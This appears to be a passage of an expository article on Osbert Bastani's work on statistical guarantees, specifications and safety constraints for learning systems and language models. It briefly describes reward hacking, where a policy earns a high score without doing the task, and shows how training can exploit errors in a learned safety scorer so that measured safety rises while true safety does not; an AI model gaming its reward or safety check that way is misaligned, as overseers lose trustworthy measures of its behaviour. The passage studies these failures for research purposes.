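| Style in use | Misses, uncorrected | Average set size, uncorrected | Misses, corrected | Average set size, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick drawings | 6.9% | 5.9 | 6.7% | 6.1 |
| Sketches | 14.2% | 13.1 | 7.8% | 40.3 |
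| Paintings | 15.9% | 15.4 | 7.6% | 52.8 |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 36.4 | 7.8% | 216.4 |

The correction worked in every case, but a set of 216 labels out of 345 is almost useless. The classifier mislabels 71% of infographics, and no correction can add information the classifier lacks. A set of all 345 labels would satisfy any coverage guarantee, and a cruder correction in the same test returned that set for infographics.

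Besides unchanged answers, the method requires that every kind of input that occurs in use have some chance of appearing in the calibration data, or its weight would be infinite. The distributions must also be smooth within each group. Park and colleagues set the degree of smoothness by hand and leave a rigorous way of estimating it to future work. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) shows that PAC prediction sets are uninformative if the shift is completely unknown.

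*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) covers the opposite case, where some answers become more or less common but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. In a pandemic, for example, more patients have the disease but their symptoms don't change. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and at a new hospital it flags 26% of all patients. If a share s of them is sick, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.26, so s = 0.2. If half the calibration patients were sick, each sick calibration patient gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each healthy one gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

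With more than two diagnoses, this becomes a system of linear equations, which has a unique solution only if the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each label to each kind of patient) is invertible. For example, if a classifier flagged sick and healthy patients equally often, its output could not be used to estimate s. Since the table's entries are estimates, Si and colleagues put an interval around each and carry the intervals through every step of solving the equations. Their sets stayed within the error limit on all five datasets they tried, while those from a version that ignored the uncertainty in the weights did not.

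Anyone using these methods has to decide which kind of shift has occurred, and often can't tell from unlabelled data alone. A new variant of the disease with different symptoms would break the label-shift assumption, and the guarantee would fail without warning.

Reinforcement learning causes its own distribution shift because a new policy visits new states. This is a serious problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy has to learn from a fixed dataset. Bastani co-developed two methods for this setting. SMODICE keeps the states the policy visits close to those in the dataset, and CODAC trains the policy to act conservatively where it is uncertain.

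### Adding up the errors

The third premise, that bounds on components combine, relies on adding their error rates. The sum is a valid bound whether or not the failures are related, but it grows with the number of steps. If each step fails at most 1% of the time, five steps are guaranteed to all succeed at least 95% of the time, while a hundred steps have no guarantee. If the failures were independent, all hundred steps would succeed about 37% of the time, but one would have to show that independence. To guarantee 95% over a hundred steps by addition, each step may fail at most 0.05% of the time. Certifying that rate at δ = 0.00001 takes about 23,000 examples per step instead of 1,146, even with no misses.

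Bounding the whole run at once is often better, as in the half-cheetah test. Park and colleagues do this for a shielded robot that moves through simulated rooms and sees only camera images. The shield in the previous section simulated the backup policy from the robot's exact state. Here, a network estimates from the image whether the robot can still stop safely, and the robot stops permanently if the estimated danger passes a threshold.

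Park and colleagues run the learned policy without a shield and measure how often a run becomes unsafe. They also measure how often the network fails to flag the first unsafe moment in such a run. Multiplying these two rates, rather than adding up the network's errors at every step, gives a bound on how often the shielded robot becomes unsafe, however long the run. The learned policy became unsafe in about 70% of runs, so the network could miss about one in seven first unsafe moments and still meet a 10% limit (0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1). The shielded robot met its safety target but reached its goal less often. The guarantee applies only to the simulator, and they don't address the move to a real robot.

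For programs in general, Bastani is working on passing the sets through the code. If one detector returns {1, 2} as the possible number of people in a room and another returns {0, 1} for the next room, a program that adds the two counts returns {1, 2, 3}. The error rates of the two detectors still add up, and the sets can grow at every step.

### Language models

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023, with Bastani as a co-author) combines two bounds to answer questions with a language model. The system retrieves passages from a source such as Wikipedia, and the model answers from them. Either step can fail, so TRAQ splits the total allowed error rate between them, for example 10% into 4% for retrieval and 6% for answering. It retrieves a set of passages that contains the most relevant one with high probability. For each passage, it samples 30 answers from the model, groups those that mean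 the same, and uses each group's share of the samples as the model's confidence in that meaning. It keeps the meanings with confidence above a threshold and pools them across passages.

Any split of the budget is valid, but some give smaller sets. TRAQ searches for a good split, which made the sets 16.2% smaller on average at the higher coverage levels. On biomedical questions with GPT-3.5, sets with 90% coverage still contained 8.9 different meanings on average, and 16.3 with a PAC guarantee. For the question of who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*, TRAQ returned five names, including the correct answer, James Mason, and Judy Garland herself.

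A more basic objection is that a set drawn from a model's samples can't contain an answer the model never produces. Li and colleagues assume that a correct answer is always among the 30 samples and that the relevant passage is among the top 20. They kept only test questions that met both conditions, so the experiments don't measure how often the guarantee would fail on ordinary questions. They suggest adding "I do not know" to the set when the model can't answer. The guarantee would then hold again, but it would no longer ensure an answer to those questions.

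Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different group, largely concede the objection in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* and measure its size by counting the calibration questions for which no sample is correct. If this happens for 150 questions out of 1,000, no way of choosing among the samples can bring the error rate much below 15%, and their method offers a guarantee only above that floor. In tests with five models and 20 samples per question, coverage typically held when the target error rate was above the floor and fell short when it was below. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but by less and less. The method gives an ordinary conformal guarantee, which is also weaker than a PAC guarantee.

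The objection doesn't apply to every kind of prediction set. *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) represents sets of programs as partial programs, which are programs with holes. The algorithm starts with the model's own program and replaces uncertain parts with holes until, with high probability, some way of filling them gives the correct program. For instance, it might return `sorted(names, reverse=??)` if only the sort direction is uncertain. A hole stands for every piece of code that could go there, including code the model would never generate. The set may be enormous, but a programmer can quickly read the partial program and see what to check. As with labels, a set can be valid but useless, because a program that is just one large hole covers everything.

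### Checking fairness by sampling

Bastani has also used sampling to decide whether a model has a given property, rather than to bound its errors. In 2019 he and his co-authors applied this to fairness. Suppose a bank wants its model to approve women at least 80% as often as men. The method samples applicants, runs the model on them, and puts a margin of error around each group's approval rate. It computes the margins with a concentration inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. It stops sampling as soon as the margins are small enough to tell whether the model meets the 80% requirement.

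For example, if the estimates are 45% for women and 50% for men, each give or take 5 points, the ratio could be anywhere from 40/55 = 0.73 to 50/45 = 1.11, so sampling has to continue. Once the margins shrink to 1 point, the ratio is at least 44/51 = 0.86 and the model passes. Because the method checks after each batch whether it can stop, the margins have to hold at every sample size at once, which makes them somewhat wider than usual. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the method may never stop. The result applies only to the population that the sampled applicants represent, so a bank whose applicants change would have to run the check again.

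## Stating the right goal, and what happens when people use the system

A solver can prove that a controller meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what its author wanted. The cart-pole policies, for example, kept the pole up as required but never brought it to rest. In reinforcement learning, people usually state a goal as a reward function, a numerical score that training maximises, and good reward functions are hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. A poor reward can lead to reward hacking, where the policy earns a high score without doing the task.

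### Goals written as formulas

Suppose a robot has to reach point A and then point B while avoiding an obstacle. Whoever writes the reward has to decide how much a collision should cost compared with reaching A. The robot also needs a memory, because the right move from a given spot depends on whether it has already been to A. And if the reward comes only at the end of the whole task, a robot that starts with random movements may never earn any. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, built a tool, SPECTRL, that handles these problems automatically. The user writes

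achieve (reach A; reach B) ensuring (avoid obstacle)

and SPECTRL turns this into a reward. Besides putting tasks in sequence and adding conditions that must always hold, the user can offer a choice between tasks.

SPECTRL first builds a monitor, which tracks whether the robot is heading for A, heading for B or finished. The policy receives this information along with the robot's position. When the robot comes within 1 unit of A or B, it counts as having reached that point, and the monitor stores 1 minus its distance from the point. The monitor also stores the robot's smallest distance to the obstacle so far. The reward for a finished run is the lowest of these three numbers, so a run that hits the obstacle can't score above zero. A robot that gets within 0.3 units of A and 0.2 of B, and never comes closer than 0.4 to the obstacle, scores min(0.7, 0.8, 0.4) = 0.4.

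An unfinished run earns partial credit:

closeness + 2C(d − D) + L

Closeness measures how near the robot came to completing its current stage, and C is the largest absolute value closeness can have. The robot has completed d of the D stages, and L is a lower limit on the score of a finished run. If we ignore the obstacle and set C = 10, D = 2 and L = 0, a robot that never gets nearer to A than 3 units scores (1 − 3) + 20 × (0 − 2) = −42. One that reaches A and then gets within 5 units of B scores (1 − 5) + 20 × (1 − 2) = −24.

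Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run that scores higher than another before this shaping also scores higher afterwards. When actions have predictable results, the best policy therefore stays the best. When chance plays a part, the best policy can change, because training maximises the average score. Suppose a finished run scores 0.5. A policy that finishes 90% of the time and otherwise scores −42 averages about −3.8, while one that finishes 85% of the time and otherwise scores −24 averages about −3.2, so training would favour the second policy even though it fails more often. The shaping still worked well in their experiments. On seven tasks for a simulated robot with noisy movements, SPECTRL learned policies that succeeded at least 97% of the time, although on the two longest tasks one training run in five fell short.

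SPECTRL still learns the whole task at once, which works poorly for long tasks. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, turn the formula into a graph instead. Each node is a region, such as the area around A, and each edge is the subtask of getting safely from one region to the next. Their algorithm, DiRL, works outwards from the start:

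1. Pick the unprocessed region that the robot can reach most reliably with the policies trained so far.
2. Run those policies to see where in the region the robot arrives.
3. For each edge leaving the region, train a neural network from those arrival points, then run it repeatedly to estimate its chance of success, p.
4. Give the edge a cost of −log p, and repeat until the region picked is one where the task ends.

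Adding these costs along a path is equivalent to multiplying the chances of success, so DiRL can find the most reliable path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes. Suppose the robot can reach its goal through either of two rooms. It gets to the first room 90% of the time and from there to the goal 80% of the time, so this path works 72% of the time. It gets to the second room 99% of the time, but the door beyond is usually shut and the robot gets through only 1% of the time, so this path works less than 1% of the time. The formula contains no information about the door, so DiRL has to learn how often the robot gets through by trying.

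Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DiRL with other methods on five increasingly long tasks in a simulated building with 16 rooms. DiRL quickly learned good policies for all five. A method that trained a single network end to end, using the formula's score as the reward, performed poorly. None of the other methods, including SPECTRL, could handle anything longer than the second task. The training DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges.

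Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the translation from formula to graph is exact, meaning that a run satisfies the formula if and only if it follows a permitted path through the graph. But they can't rule out failure, as the toy Pong proof does. They can prove only that the robot's chance of completing the task is at least the product of the chances along its path, and those chances are estimates from sampling. DiRL may also miss the best path, because the chance of completing an edge depends on where the robot ended the previous one. A policy trained only to reach A may stop on the wrong side of A for going on to B. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024), which adopts the SPECTRL language, addresses this by making each edge's policy depend on the subtasks still to come.

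A formula is easier to check than a reward function because a person can read it and notice what it leaves out. If no one notices, the robot can follow the formula and still do harm. The formula above mentions only one obstacle, so a robot that follows it may knock down a person standing between A and B. Both methods also assume that software can tell, in any state, whether each condition holds, which is again a problem if the robot relies on a camera.

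### Goals written by a language model

Dividing a task into stages doesn't help much when a single stage is hard to learn, such as making a robot hand spin a pen. For such tasks, Ma and colleagues built Eureka, a system that uses a language model, GPT-4, to write the reward function. Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the relevant source code of the simulator, and GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a policy in simulation with each one and measures how well the policy performs. It then gives GPT-4 the best reward function, with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. Each run has five rounds and each task gets five runs, so Eureka tries 400 reward functions per task.

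In one example, the repetition corrected a mistake in GPT-4's first reward for turning an object in a robot hand. That reward included a term that grew with the distance between the fingertips and the object, so it rewarded the hand for staying away. The improved version rewarded the hand for staying close and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Some of these wins may be ties, since 83% of 29 is 24, which is also the number of tasks in the detailed results where Eureka did better than the human reward or about as well. Eureka also optimised directly for the measure used in the comparison. The result is still impressive, because the experts were the researchers who had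 designed the tasks.

But someone still has to supply that measure, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match what people intend. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and told GPT-4 what to change. The resulting policy ran a little slower than the one Eureka had found by itself, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

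A high score in simulation can also come from straining the motors in ways a real robot can't sustain. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) put a policy trained with plain Eureka on a real robot dog, and it failed to walk. Unlike Eureka, DrEureka tells GPT-4 to include safety terms in the reward, for instance to encourage smooth and stable movement. It then varies one physical property of the simulator at a time, such as friction, to find the range in which the policy still works. GPT-4 chooses narrower ranges within these limits, and the final policies train under conditions drawn at random from those ranges.

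The robot dog's task was to walk at 2 metres per second. With a reward and ranges designed by people, it walked at 1.32 metres per second. DrEureka's 16 policies averaged 1.66, and the best reached 1.83. The average is the fairer comparison, because Ma and colleagues found the best policy by trying all 16 on the real robot. When they withheld the tested ranges from GPT-4, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cut-out. DrEureka also trained the dog to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing human design. The dog stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, where a strap limited its movement, and for over four minutes outdoors.

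All of these are measurements, and nobody has proved that the dog won't fall. Even showing statistically that it falls in at most 1% of runs would take hundreds of runs on the real robot.

Bastani also co-developed VIP (2022) and LIV (2023), which learn rewards from videos of people doing things, so that a robot can pick up a new task from a few demonstrations or a description in words. Bastani reports that robots using such models can fold cloth, but people can't inspect the learned rewards the way they can inspect Eureka's code.

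### Safety as a constraint on language models

Language models usually learn to be helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is the score of a second model that predicts people's preferences. A single score has to trade helpfulness against safety. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, with Bastani as a co-author, keep them apart. They look for the model π that maximises

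E[r] − β × KL(π, π₀), subject to E[g] − E₀[g] ≥ b

Here r scores an answer's helpfulness and g scores its safety. E is the average over the new model's answers, and E₀ is the average over the answers of the original model, π₀. KL measures how far the new model's answers drift from the original's, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The constraint requires average safety to rise by at least b over the original model's.

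The standard approach is to give safety a weight, λ, and maximise r + λg. Earlier methods adjusted λ during training, which took a lot of computation and was often unstable. Huang and colleagues show that the right λ can be calculated beforehand from the original model's answers, so the model needs to be trained only once. This works because the best model at any given λ has an explicit formula, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to π₀ × exp((r + λg)/β).

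For example, suppose the original model gives a helpful but unsafe answer half the time (r = 1, g = 0) and a safe but unhelpful one the other half (r = 0, g = 1), and β = 1. With λ = 0, the new model gives the unsafe answer 73% of the time. To raise average safety from 0.5 to 0.75, the safe answer must be three times as likely as the unsafe one, so exp(λ − 1) = 3 and λ ≈ 2.1. The new model then satisfies the constraint but still gives the unsafe answer a quarter of the time, because the constraint applies only to the average.

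In practice, g is a learned model and makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues prove that if its typical error is ε, true safety still rises by at least b minus some multiple of ε, provided that the constraints are achievable under the learned scores. But ε is the typical error on the original model's answers, and training changes the answers. Suppose all answers are equally safe and helpful, but the safety model scores one kind 10 points too high, and the original model gives that kind once in 10,000 answers. By Huang and colleagues' definition, ε is about 0.14. With λ/β = 1, training multiplies the frequency of that kind relative to other answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it makes up 69% of the new model's answers. Measured safety rises by nearly 7 points, but true safety doesn't rise. The theorem still holds because the multiple of ε is about 50.

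The experiments don't settle how serious this is. Huang and colleagues' predicted safety gains closely matched those they measured after training, but they used the same safety model to predict and to measure. When they used GPT-4 Turbo as a separate judge, their best method gave safer answers than the other methods they compared at any given level of helpfulness.

The calculation of λ also assumes that training can produce any distribution of answers, but a real network can represent only some of them. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues, including Bastani, return to alternating between training the model and adjusting λ. They prove that this finds the best constrained model up to a gap that depends on what the network can represent. Their result accounts for the network's limits, but it still counts an answer as safe if the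 safety model scores it highly.

### What people do with the system

Even a system that does what its designers intended can have effects they didn't want. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students across three grades in Turkey. While practising mathematics problems, some students had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, with prompts designed to protect learning, for instance by giving hints instead of answers. A control group practised without AI, and all three groups then took an exam without it.

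| Group | Practice grades, compared with control | Later exam without AI, compared with control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely avoided |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and so learned less. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a more accurate one wouldn't necessarily help. Even if someone had proved every GPT Base answer correct, students could still have relied on those answers instead of working out their own. The harm appeared only when students no longer had the AI, so no test of its answers would have found it. Both tutors used GPT-4 but differed in how they let students use it. FutureEd's *From the Field* groups the experiment with a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking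 that leads to learning, though how common this is remains unsettled.

People can also misread a system. Bastani and Himabindu Lakkaraju, a researcher at Harvard, showed that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still hide its biases, for example by mentioning postcodes when the model relies on race. In their user study, misleading explanations led domain experts to trust a model they should have rejected. Researchers can calculate how well an explanation matches a model, but they need a user study to learn what readers conclude from it. Bastani and Lakkaraju later developed explanations that stay accurate when the data change.

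Bastani and Lakkaraju also worked on actionable recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision after a model rejects them. Their method trains models so that such a change exists with high probability. For a loan applicant, the change might be paying off a debt, though the guarantee doesn't ensure that the applicant can afford to.

In another experiment, Osbert and Hamsa Bastani and a colleague used reinforcement learning to advise people. Participants managed a virtual kitchen, and an algorithm compared their decisions with those of an optimal policy to find the one simple tip that would help most. These tips improved performance more than tips chosen by simpler methods. Participants combined the tips with their own experience and discovered strategies that weren't in the tips. Analyzing the optimal policy could not have predicted this, because it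 depended on how people used the advice.
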